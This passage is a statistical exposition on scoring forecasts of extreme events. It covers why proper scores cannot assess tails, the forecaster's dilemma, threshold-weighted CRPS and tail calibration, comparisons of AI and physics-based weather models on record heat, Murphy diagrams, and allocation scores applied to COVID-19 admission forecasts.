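| Forecast | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes too small | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| Truth | 5.8 | 10.0 | 0.58 |
| Extremes too large | 11.2 | 20.9 | 0.68 |

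A forecaster who roughly doubles the extreme quantiles therefore gets the same score as one who more than halves them. This example is weaker evidence than the theorem, because both forecasts are also wrong about ordinary values, and because under any proper score some forecasts that err in opposite directions get the same score.

### The mixture argument

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extends the result to all proper scores with finite expected values. Let G be the true distribution and H a distribution with a heavier tail. The forecast F is a mixture with weight 1 − λ on G and a small weight λ on H, like the contaminated forecast above.

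Imagine for a moment that outcomes come from F itself. F is then the honest forecast, so a forecaster who issues G cannot do better on average. A share 1 − λ of these outcomes comes from G, and a share λ from H. Whatever F loses to G on the outcomes from G, it must therefore make up on the outcomes from H. But on those outcomes F cannot do better than H, the honest forecast for them. So

(1 − λ) × (excess of F when G is true) ≤ λ × (excess of G when H is true).

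The excess on the right is a fixed number, so the penalty for F shrinks to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, far enough out in the tail almost all of the probability under F comes from H, so F is never tail equivalent to G.

If G is the standard normal, H is the normal with standard deviation 10, and λ is 1%, the inequality limits the excess to 0.018 for the CRPS and 0.48 for the log score. The actual excesses are far smaller, at 0.0002 and 0.007.

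The same reasoning rules out asking forecasters for a summary of the tail directly. The extreme value index measures how slowly a tail thins out. If the probability of exceeding x shrinks like x to the power −1/γ, the index is γ. A mixture of a distribution with index 0.1 and one with index 0.5 has index 0.5, whatever the proportions. Suppose some score made the true index the unique best report. Under the pure distribution with index 0.1, a report of 0.1 would score better than a report of 0.5 by some margin. Mixing in a tiny share of the other distribution changes the expected scores only slightly, so 0.1 would still score better, although the true index would now be 0.5. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, asking for any finite number of other quantities alongside the index does not help. By contrast, expected shortfall, the average over the worst share of outcomes,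 can be scored together with a quantile.

Using many proper scores at once does not solve the problem either, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Suppose every forecast with too heavy a tail had an excess of at least some fixed amount c under at least one score in a collection. By the inequality above, the excess of G when H is true would then be at least c(1 − λ)/λ under some score in the collection. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, the excess across the collection would have no upper limit for any forecast with too light a tail, however slight the error, and the collection could not rank two imperfect forecasts. Allen and colleagues call this "all or nothing" and propose checking the calibration of the tail separately instead.

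### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that, for a given truth and tolerance, one can construct a forecast with a wrong tail whose expected score is within that tolerance of the truth's. They do not imply that a particular forecast with a wrong tail will score well. Under a strictly proper score, any fixed wrong forecast has a positive expected excess, which can be large. The mixture argument concerns forecasts whose tails are too heavy. In the contamination example, the log score penalized that error lightly and penalized omitting a heavy part that existed about sixty times as much. For the CRPS, the construction by Taillardat and colleagues shows that a tail that is too light can also go almost unpenalized.

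Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, object that the same argument would count against scoring almost anything. For example, if a forecaster adds to the standard normal a one-in-a-million chance of a value from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1,000, the variance doubles, but the expected excess CRPS is less than a billionth. Yet nobody concludes that proper scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. With n observations and a contaminating weight of λ, the data will probably contain no trace of the contamination if nλ is small, so no method could detect it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues conclude that expected scores are still valuable for extremes, provided the user is not interested only in quantities such as the extreme value index.

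This reply seems right for most users of forecasts. The index describes what happens as x grows without limit, while a hospital or a flood authority is concerned with a particular threshold. Whether admissions will exceed 180 is a yes-or-no question, for which the Brier score is strictly proper. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves note that applied work often needs a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and that these are easier to score than the index.

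The difficulty at a finite threshold is a shortage of data. Suppose an event happens on 1% of days, one forecaster says 1%, and another says 0.1%. The average gap between their Brier scores reaches twice its standard error after about 2,000 days, and the gap between their log scores does so after about 1,100. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by a factor of ten would therefore take three years or more of daily forecasts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* likewise warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

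A score can also assess the index itself if it applies to something other than the whole forecast. In the contamination example, the wide part has only 1% of the probability overall but supplies 99% of the values above 4, so a score computed only from values that far out would compare two very different distributions. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) uses this for tails that thin out like a power of x. The method divides each of the largest outcomes by the largest outcome not among them, then scores the forecast's tail against these ratios. With a smaller contaminating weight, the heavy part dominates only further out, so a fixed threshold would not be enough, and the method's threshold rises as the sample grows.

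## Giving the tail more weight

For an organiser who cares mainly about outbreaks, the CRPS and the WIS penalise a poorly forecast tail too lightly. The sound methods for correcting this keep every day in the average and put the extra weight inside the score. Averaging the usual score over only the days on which something extreme happened rewards forecasters who predict disaster every day.

### Judging forecasters only on the disasters

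People often judge forecasts this way. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, the press singled out the economists who had predicted it. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists who had not warned the public, and an appeals court cleared them years later. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday, where someone immediately asks whether the forecast had predicted it.

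Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, compared three forecasters in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. One forecaster knew μ and issued the true distribution. Another always issued the long-run distribution, the standard normal. The third, an "extremist", knew μ but added 2.5 to it every time.

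| Forecaster | CRPS, all rounds | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, all rounds | Log score, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. In this set-up, μ averages only y/3 in rounds with outcome y, because most of an extreme outcome comes from the part nobody could predict. The top 5% of outcomes average 2.06. In those rounds the true distribution is centred at 0.69 on average, 1.37 too low, while the extremist's forecast is centred at 3.19, 1.13 too high.

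The same arithmetic applies to forecasters who report a single number. A forecaster who always reports the true mean will be too low by 2y/3 on average when the outcome is y, so the shortfall grows with the size of the event. Critics can easily mistake this for an inability to predict extremes.

Restricting the average to extreme days weights scores by the outcome, which the section on honest forecasts showed to be improper. The best report becomes the forecaster's own distribution restricted to the outcomes that are scored. If the hospital has an outbreak on 1% of days and only days with more than 180 patients are scored, almost all the scored days are outbreak days, so the best report is an outbreak forecast every day of the year. The forecaster's dilemma is the choice between honest forecasts that look poor on the scored days and exaggerated ones that look prescient.

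The effect depends on how predictable the events are. When Lerch and colleagues made μ account for most of the variation, the true distribution also scored best on the extreme outcomes. Selecting days by the forecast is harmless, because the forecast is known in advance. A scorer can look separately at days when the forecast was high, as long as every forecaster is scored on the same days.

### Weighting the outcome values

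The CRPS adds up a squared gap, (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², over all values x. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the gap at each x by a weight w(x) before adding up:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Like any average of Brier scores, this weighted score is proper as long as the weights are not negative and the scorer fixes them in advance. The usual choice is a weight of 1 above some threshold t and 0 below. The bed-by-bed sum behind the CRPS then includes only the charges for beds numbered above t.

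We can compute the threshold-weighted CRPS by replacing every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and taking the ordinary CRPS of the result. This clipping leaves both cumulative distribution curves unchanged above t and makes them zero below it, so only the gap above t contributes to the score. For an ensemble, we clip each member and the outcome, then use the usual formula.

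The small hospital from earlier expects 100 patients with probability 0.6, 120 with probability 0.25, and 150 with probability 0.15, the chance that its neighbour closes. With t = 130, the clipped forecast is 130 with probability 0.85 and 150 with probability 0.15. If 150 patients arrive, the average distance between a draw and the outcome is 0.85 × 20 = 17. Half the average distance between two draws is 0.85 × 0.15 × 20 = 2.55, so the score is 14.45. If 120 arrive, the clipped outcome is 130, and the score is 20 × 0.15² = 0.45.

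That 0.45 prevents the dilemma. On a day without an extreme event, a forecaster is still penalized for the probability they gave to one. Someone who predicted 150 patients with certainty would get a penalty of 20 on each such day.

The threshold-weighted CRPS restored the right order in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With the threshold at 1.64, the score was 0.018 for the true distribution, 0.019 for the long-run one and 0.575 for the extremist. In the hospital with outbreaks, the averages are:

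| Forecaster | CRPS, all days | CRPS, only days above 180 | Threshold-weighted CRPS (t = 180), all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes outbreaks correctly | 14.03 | 283 | 2.18 |
| Ignores outbreaks | 14.06 | 288 | 2.20 |
| Predicts an outbreak every day | 269 | 29 | 190 |

The threshold may differ between days or places, as long as it is set using only information from before the outcome. Weather researchers often use the highest value on record at each location. The weight may also rise smoothly instead of jumping at the threshold. For any weight, the score equals the CRPS computed after transforming both the forecast and the outcome by the running total of the weights. The log-scale CRPS in the section on honest forecasts is the case w(x) = 1/x.

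### Weighting the levels

The quantile-weighted CRPS instead multiplies the quantile score at each level by a weight and sums the results over the levels. Each level corresponds to a ratio between the loss from a missing unit and the price of a unit, so the weights determine how much buyers with each ratio count toward the score.

Suppose that only levels above 0.9 count. These correspond to buyers for whom a missing bed costs more than ten times the price of a bed. Under the small hospital's forecast, these buyers all stock 150 beds. If 120 patients arrive, each buyer has 30 spare beds and a quantile score of 2(1 − τ) × 30, which adds up to 0.30 over the levels from 0.9 to 1. If 150 arrive, the score is zero.

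A rival forecaster ignores the neighbour's possible closure and moves its probability to 120 patients. The same buyers then stock 120, and if 150 patients arrive, the quantile score of 2τ × 30 adds up to 5.70. If the first forecast is the true distribution, the two weighted scores compare as follows:

| Score | Forecast | 100 arrive | 120 arrive | 150 arrive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted, above 130 beds | Includes closure | 0.45 | 0.45 | 14.45 | 2.55 |
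| | Ignores closure | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3.00 |
| Quantile-weighted, above level 0.9 | Includes closure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.38 |
| | Ignores closure | 0.20 | 0 | 5.70 | 0.98 |

Ignoring the closure raises the ordinary CRPS by 8%, the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18% and the quantile-weighted CRPS by 160%.

### Which weights suit which question

Weighting by threshold suits a question about a fixed value, such as whether the forecasts are good for days with more than 180 patients, or for rivers higher than a flood wall. Weighting by quantile level suits a buyer who makes a new decision each day and always faces the same costs, such as the shop buying strawberries.

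Suppose that the hospital's forecast has mean 60 and standard deviation 10 on a summer day, and mean 140 and standard deviation 20 on a winter day. The 0.99 quantiles are 83 and 187 beds. Weighting by quantile level counts both fully, although 83 patients would not strain the hospital. Weighting only demand above a threshold of 180 beds ignores the summer day, unless the forecaster wrongly warned of demand that high. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, call the quantile-weighted version generally less useful for extremes because the region it emphasises in each forecast may contain ordinary outcomes. That objection doesn't apply to the shop, whose owner wants the right stock every morning.

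Both scores are proper, but neither is strictly proper if some of the weights are zero. With a threshold of 130, a forecaster who gives probability 0.85 to an empty hospital and 0.15 to 150 patients ties with the small hospital's true forecast. If only levels above 0.9 have weight, all forecasts with the same quantiles at those levels get the same score. A weight that is positive everywhere, such as 1 below the threshold and 6 above it, makes the threshold-weighted score strictly proper wherever the CRPS is. Reporting the ordinary CRPS beside the weighted one also exposes such forecasts.

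### How much a weighted score can detect

Weighting removes errors about ordinary days from the score, but the CRPS still penalises a forecast only lightly for leaving out a small probability. In the hospital with outbreaks, the forecaster who ignores them has a threshold-weighted CRPS only 0.9% worse than the forecaster who includes them. The average gap between the two reaches twice its standard error after about 1,900 days with the ordinary CRPS and about 1,600 with the weighted one, and those 1,600 days include only 16 outbreaks. With the ordinary log score, this takes about 450 days.

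Lerch and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the power of statistical tests. The outcomes were standard normal, and the rival forecast was a heavier-tailed Student t distribution with the same variance. They chose the sample size so that five outcomes on average fell beyond the threshold. Diebold-Mariano tests with weighted scores were no more powerful than those with the ordinary log score, and far out in the tail they were much less powerful. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. The most powerful test between two given distributions uses the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total log scores.

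The lemma applies only when one of the two forecasts is the truth, so it doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts is better in the tail. Weighted scores are for that comparison, and they can rank the forecasts differently from the unweighted score however much data there is. To get the sensitivity of the log score, a scorer can use the censored likelihood score, which applies the log score after clipping. It uses the forecast's density above the threshold and only its total probability below.

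### Weather models on record-breaking days

The largest recent tests of these methods come from weather forecasting. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that AI weather models underestimate the intensity of record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that they do so by more when the record is broken by a wider margin. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four issue a single value, and the comparison of intensities used only cases where a record was broken.

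Both features favour HRES. Developers train such AI models to minimise squared error, so the models predict the mean of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of the mean is too low on days that turn out extreme. HRES simulates a single course of the weather, which can exceed the mean. Biegert and colleagues therefore turned each model's single values into distributions with isotonic distributional regression, the recalibration method from the section on spread, before applying the threshold-weighted CRPS. They call the result the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, which measures how much information a forecast contains about extremes, regardless of any consistent bias.

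The comparison used about 20 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 2020 for each variable and lead time. The thresholds included the record high and low for each calendar month since 1979. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. This result describes potential skill, because the recalibration used the same outcomes as the scoring. For Pangu-Weather and HRES, fitting the recalibration to earlier years largely preserved their ranking at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

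For extreme rainfall, the comparison between models depends on how the scorer treats each model's map. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compares GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based model of the United States with a much finer grid, over 32 months. It treats the values at grid points in a neighbourhood around each rain gauge as an ensemble and scores that ensemble above the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall. With neighbourhoods of about the same size, HRRR predicted extreme rain better than GraphCast only at short lead times. Enlarging the neighbourhood changed HRRR's scores for extremes more than GraphCast's.

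Newer AI models produce ensembles, which need no conversion. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. They set the threshold at the local record for the calendar month since 1979, then raised it in steps measured in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. They checked the forecasts against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

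Two days ahead, the four AI models' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the heat record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, their advantage at the record was only 2% to 10%. Results for wind were mixed. Two of the models had an ordinary CRPS for wind almost 20% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, but they beat it on wind records.

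For one of the four, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the sound score and the selective one gave opposite verdicts on heat two days ahead:

| Threshold | Cases beyond it | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | Ordinary CRPS, only those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 5,129 | 21% better | 3% worse |
| Two standard deviations beyond | 28 | 61% better | 18% worse |

The figures compare WeatherNext 2 with the physics-based ensemble. The ensemble predicted heat above the higher threshold about eight times as often as it occurred, and the selective score does not penalise these false alarms. WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two-thirds as often as it occurred.

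With the threshold set at the record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record was broken. Giving little probability to events that do not happen is a skill, but a different one from predicting the events that do. For cold, by contrast, all four AI models also scored better on the extreme cases, even at the higher threshold. The 28 heat cases are grid cells at particular times, and neighbouring cells may belong to one heatwave, so there may be even fewer independent events.

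Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied heat in the same year on a finer grid. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, and 21% better for an operational version of GenCast, another AI ensemble. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

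These results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's own analysis of current conditions, which contained 795,818 record cases. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble beat both AI models on the Brier score for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again had better Brier scores than the ensemble, by 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for GenCast.

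Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar sensitivity. When they replaced ERA5 with the European Centre's analysis, the three AI models that start from ERA5 became 43% to 61% worse than the physics-based ensemble on ordinary CRPS for temperature. The evidence for the AI ensembles on heat is good, particularly because of the station data, but both ensemble papers rest on a single year of weather.

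### Training on a weighted score

Developers can also use a weighted score to fit a model. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tested this on three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. About 2.5% of the observations exceeded the paper's threshold of 12.5 metres per second. The paper trained three kinds of model on the CRPS alone, then again on the CRPS plus five times the threshold-weighted CRPS, and tested them on the following 15 months.

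| Model | Tail miscalibration | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 45% lower | 0.09% worse | 0.12% better |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | 49% lower | 0.11% worse | 0.28% better |
| Generative neural network | 49% lower | 0.15% worse | 0.43% better |

Tail miscalibration measures how far the forecasts are from passing the check in the next part. It fell by almost half, while the CRPS barely worsened. Overall calibration became 14% worse for the simple regression but improved slightly for the neural networks. For the simple regression, adding a penalty for tail miscalibration itself reduced it more, by 65%, but made the CRPS 4.8% worse and almost tripled overall miscalibration, which had been low.

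The paper also trained each neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 copies had almost the same CRPS, but their tail calibration varied widely. Choosing a model by its CRPS therefore leaves its tail calibration largely to chance. The weighted training reduced this variation.

### Tail calibration

Calibration of the whole forecast does not guarantee calibration of its tail. Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately, in two parts, for a high threshold t:

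1. **Occurrence.** Count the outcomes above t and divide by the sum of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding t. The ratio should be close to 1. A higher ratio means that the forecasts underestimated how often the threshold would be exceeded.
2. **Severity.** For each outcome y above t, compute (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), the probability that the forecast gave to a value of y or less, given that the value exceeds t. These numbers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

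For the planner's usual forecast and a threshold of 140 beds, F(140) is 0.977 and F(150) is 0.994, so a day with 150 patients gives a severity value of about 0.73. The two parts can also be combined in one plot, which shows, for each u between 0 and 1, the number of severity values up to u divided by the same sum of probabilities. The curve should follow the diagonal.

Both parts are necessary because a forecaster who overstates the probability of every value above t by the same factor passes the severity check, however large the factor. The severity check also uses only days with extreme outcomes, so on its own it brings back the forecaster's dilemma. When training in the wind-speed paper penalised only poor severity, the forecasts became much worse on every other measure.

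The check can find errors that barely change the CRPS. In the contamination example, the forecaster who wrongly adds a wide part with 1% weight expects about five values above 4 in 1,500 days, whereas the true distribution will almost certainly produce none. Wessel and colleagues applied the check to record heat. The ratio of observed to forecast records was 1.48 for the physics-based ensemble, 0.72 for its corrected version and 0.97 for WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven and colleagues use the inverse ratio, forecast over observed, so a value above 1 means too many forecast records.

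Tail calibration does not rank forecasters by how much they know, so it is not a score. In a simulation of a million outcomes whose scale varied from case to case, a forecaster who knew the scale passed the check, and so did one who always issued the long-run distribution. A hospital forecaster who gives the long-run 1% chance of an outbreak every day will also pass, even if a colleague can predict outbreaks from influenza figures. Allen and colleagues suggest splitting the cases by the information available beforehand and repeating the check in each group. In the simulation, the forecaster who ignored the scale then failed.

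The impossibility theorems concern scores, so they do not rule out such a check. They also apply to weighted scores, because these are proper scores of the whole forecast. The formal definition of tail calibration requires the ratios to be right in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome. For a forecaster who always issues the same distribution, this implies tail equivalence, the property that no score can guarantee. In practice, t must be low enough for some outcomes to exceed it, and the check cannot detect an error that begins beyond the largest observed outcome.

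### Scoring only the largest outcomes

The last section introduced the idea of Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, who score only the largest outcomes. Their procedure is:

1. Divide each of the k largest outcomes by the next largest, the one ranked k + 1.
2. Score these ratios against the Pareto distribution that has the forecast's extreme value index γ, in which a ratio exceeds r with probability r to the power −1/γ.
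3. Repeat for many values of k, and compare the forecasts over a range of k in which their order is stable.

The ten days of demand in the section on quantiles illustrate the arithmetic, though they are far too few for a real test. The three largest values are 114, 121 and 139. Their ratios to the next largest, 108, are 1.06, 1.12 and 1.29, and the logarithms of these ratios average 0.14. The index with the best log score is exactly this average, which statisticians call the Hill estimator. A forecast with an index of 0.14 gets an average score of −0.83, and one with an index of 0.5 gets −0.27, where lower is better.

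For heavy-tailed distributions, whose tails thin out like a power of x, the ratios follow the Pareto distribution more closely as the sample grows and k becomes a smaller share of it. A strictly proper score of the ratios then distinguishes any two tail indices, which no proper score of the whole forecast can do reliably.

The method needs a lot of data. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated 100 samples of outcomes with an index of 1 and used the log score to choose among indices of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5 for each sample. With 1,000 outcomes per sample, about as many as a hospital collects in three years if it records one number a day, this did not reliably pick the true index, whatever share of the largest values they used. With 100,000 outcomes, it picked the true index every time for one kind of distribution, but for another kind it did so only when they used a small share.

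The theory also assumes that all outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, which suits insurance claims better than admissions that change with the season. Even for claims, the tail may differ between groups of policyholders. When the two researchers ranked five candidate distributions on American car-injury claims, the ranking changed under one way of dividing the policyholders but not under another.

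## Matching the score to a known decision

The CRPS and the WIS average over many imagined buyers because the scorer often doesn't know who will use a forecast. When the scorer does know, the average includes buyers who don't correspond to any real user. For example, a hospital may know the cost of a bed and the cost of being one bed short, or a health agency may know that it has 15,000 units of a drug to divide among the states.

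Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happens, from its value, or the benefit decision makers get from using it. Murphy also warns that value does not rise in step with quality, and may even fall as quality improves if a single measure is used to represent all aspects of quality.

### One cost ratio, or several

Suppose admissions follow the planner's usual normal distribution, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Two forecasters both report a standard deviation of 12, which is too small. One correctly centres the forecast at 100, and the other centres it at 110. The forecast centred at 100 has the better (lower) expected CRPS, 11.8 beds against 13.5.

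The hospital pays 1 for each bed and loses 10 for each one it is short, so it uses only the forecast's 0.9 quantile. With the correctly centred forecast it stocks 115.4 beds, at an average cost of 140.8 a day. With the other forecast it stocks 125.4, almost exactly the best stock of 125.6, at an average cost of 135.1 a day, because the high centre and the narrow spread cancel out at this quantile. A hospital with only this cost ratio should compare forecasters on the quantile score at level 0.9 alone. The full distribution is still worth checking, because the errors may not cancel next season.

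If the hospital is unsure of its costs, the scorer can show the score at each level instead of averaging over levels. The table gives the expected quantile scores of the two forecasts, in beds:

| Level τ | Loss per missing bed when a bed costs 1 | Centre at 100 | Centre at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 13.2 | 17.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
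| 0.9 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| All levels (CRPS) | | 11.8 | 13.5 |

The ranking changes just below level 0.75. A hospital that estimates its loss at 5 to 50 times the price of a bed can choose the higher forecast without a more exact figure, but one whose loss could be either 2 or 10 times the price has to learn more about its costs before choosing.

### Murphy diagrams

A plot over levels still assumes that every bed costs the same. The Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues named after Allan Murphy's similar plots from the 1970s, removes that assumption by plotting the average charge at each threshold θ for one level.

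Ehm and colleagues explain the yes-or-no decision behind each charge as a bet. Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays back 10 if the outcome exceeds θ. It is worth taking if the chance of exceeding θ is above 0.1, which means the 0.9 quantile is above θ. Someone who relies on a forecaster's 0.9 quantile therefore bets whenever that number is above θ. Compared with someone who knew the outcome, this bettor loses 1 by betting wrongly and forgoes 9 by wrongly staying out. Dividing these regrets by 10 gives 0.1 and 0.9, the charges for a spare bed and a missing bed. If a forecaster's average regret, divided by 10 in this way, is plotted against θ, the area under the curve is the average quantile loss.

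Ehm and colleagues say that one forecaster dominates another when the first forecaster's curve is never above the second's. Anyone who uses the quantile then does at least as well with the first forecaster. With real data, checking every θ is unnecessary because the curves change only at forecast or observed values.

The earlier example of a city and a town shows how the check works. Forecaster A gave 0.9 quantiles of 1,050 and 40 patients, B gave 1,100 and 22, and the outcomes were 1,000 and 20. That leaves six thresholds to check:

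| Threshold θ | 20 | 22 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's average charge | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B's average charge | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

B does better for thresholds from 22 to 40, and A does better from 1,050 to 1,100, so neither dominates. A has the lower quantile loss because its advantage covers 50 beds and B's covers only 18. Taking logarithms reverses the ranking because it gives beds in the town far more weight.

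A forecaster who issues the correct distribution given some information is certain to dominate everyone who has only that information or less. Real forecasts are seldom correct in this sense, and their curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 events, in artificial data modelled on a public forecasting survey. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs.

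They also drew diagrams for real forecasts, including forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest. They compared a method that used weather regimes and data from several places with a simple time-series model. Over 5,136 hours, the first method's 0.9 quantiles covered 89.7% of the outcomes, and the simple model's covered 90.9%. The first method's quantiles were lower on average, 9.2 against 9.7 metres per second, so it was sharper at about the same coverage, and its advantage was also visible in the diagram.

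The diagram also works for forecasts of a mean or of the probability of an event. For annual US inflation over 129 quarters, a survey of professional forecasters did better than a survey of consumers at low thresholds and worse at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were closer to the high inflation of the years up to 1992. But the uncertainty bands around the difference included zero at every threshold. For the probability of a recession in the current quarter, the professionals had a lower curve than a statistical model of interest rates at every ratio of cost to loss, but the gap was clearly more than chance only at low ratios.

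Drawing the diagram for every level gives a surface over levels and thresholds, and the CRPS is twice the volume under it. If a forecaster's surface is nowhere higher than a rival's, the forecaster does at least as well on the CRPS and on every threshold-weighted or quantile-weighted version of it. The forecaster may still do worse on the log score, which is not a weighted sum of these charges. Ehm and colleagues doubt that any comparably simple family of elementary scores could cover all proper scores for whole distributions.

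*Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which extends the method to expected shortfall, notes that crossing curves do not show a decision maker which forecast is better. If the curves cross inside the range of thresholds that matters, the decision maker still has to decide which part of that range matters more.

### Dividing a fixed supply

Some decisions do not break down into separate purchases. Suppose that an agency has K ventilators and must divide them among several places before it knows their needs. It cannot buy more, so the price drops out of the problem. If place i gets xᵢ ventilators and needs yᵢ, its shortage is (yᵢ − xᵢ)+, the same term as in the planner's cost. The agency looks for the division with the lowest expected total shortage,

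Σ E(Yᵢ − xᵢ)+, where the xᵢ add up to K.

One more unit lowers the expected shortage in place i by 1 − Fᵢ(xᵢ), the probability that the place runs short, as in the single buyer's problem. Moving a ventilator from Ohio to Florida therefore adds Ohio's probability of running short to the total expected shortage and subtracts Florida's, so the move helps whenever Florida's probability is higher. No move helps at the best division, so every place has the same probability of running short. If we call that probability 1 − τ, each place gets its own τ-quantile, and τ is the level at which these quantiles add up to K.

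A computer can find τ by repeatedly halving the range of possible levels. If the quantiles at level 0.5 add up to less than K, τ must be higher, so the next trial is 0.75. Gerding and colleagues note that this solution is well known in inventory management, where people often credit it to Hadley and Whitin's 1963 work.

When supply is limited and each missing unit causes a loss L, one extra unit would reduce the loss by L(1 − τ) on average. The best division gives each place the amount it would buy for itself at a price of L(1 − τ) per unit.

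Gerding and colleagues score a forecast by the shortage that its division leaves, minus the shortage that would have remained with perfect foresight:

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)+ − (Σ yᵢ − K)+.

This is called the allocation score, and it is zero if no better division was possible. Like the quantile loss, it is a regret, and it is proper for the same reason.

In one example, the forecasts of need for two places are exponential, with means of 1 and 4. The quantile of an exponential distribution with mean σ at level τ is −σ ln(1 − τ), so the two places' quantiles add up to −5 ln(1 − τ). If the supply is ten units, the sum matches it when 1 − τ is e⁻², or about 0.135. The places then get 2 and 8 units.

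Suppose that they turn out to need 1 and 10. The division leaves a shortage of 2 in one place and a spare unit in the other. Since the total need is 11, even perfect foresight would have left a shortage of 1, so the allocation score is 2 − 1 = 1. Other supplies give other scores for the same forecast and needs:

| Supply | Common level τ | Division | Shortage | Unavoidable shortage | Allocation score |
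|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 2.2 and 8.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 3 and 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is highest when the supply equals the total need. It is lower when supply is very scarce, because every unit is used wherever it goes, and when supply is plentiful, because almost any division gives each place enough. If the agency does not know its supply in advance, it can average the score over several values of K, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

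### Relative and absolute need

A second forecast in the example by Gerding and colleagues has means of 2 and 8. It also divides ten units into 2 and 8, so its allocation score is also 1. But this forecast is closer to the larger need, and its CRPS, summed over the two places, is 3.0, compared with 4.9 for the forecast with means of 1 and 4.

In an extreme case, a forecast with means of 100 and 900 divides the ten units into 1 and 9, which wastes nothing, so its allocation score is zero even though its CRPS totals 489. An agency with ten units to hand out loses nothing by relying on this forecast, because the division depends on how need compares between places. A hospital that used it to decide how many beds to staff would waste a great deal of money.

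The allocation score also links the forecasts for different places. If a forecaster changes the forecast for Ohio, only Ohio's WIS changes, but the allocation to every other state may change because the common level moves.

### US hospital admissions in the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of daily COVID-19 admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, that teams had sent to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts were for Mondays in the winter of 2021–22, 14 days ahead. They imagined an agency with 15,000 units of an unnamed supply, and each new patient needed one. That was more than enough for the country before and after the Omicron wave, but not enough at the peak.

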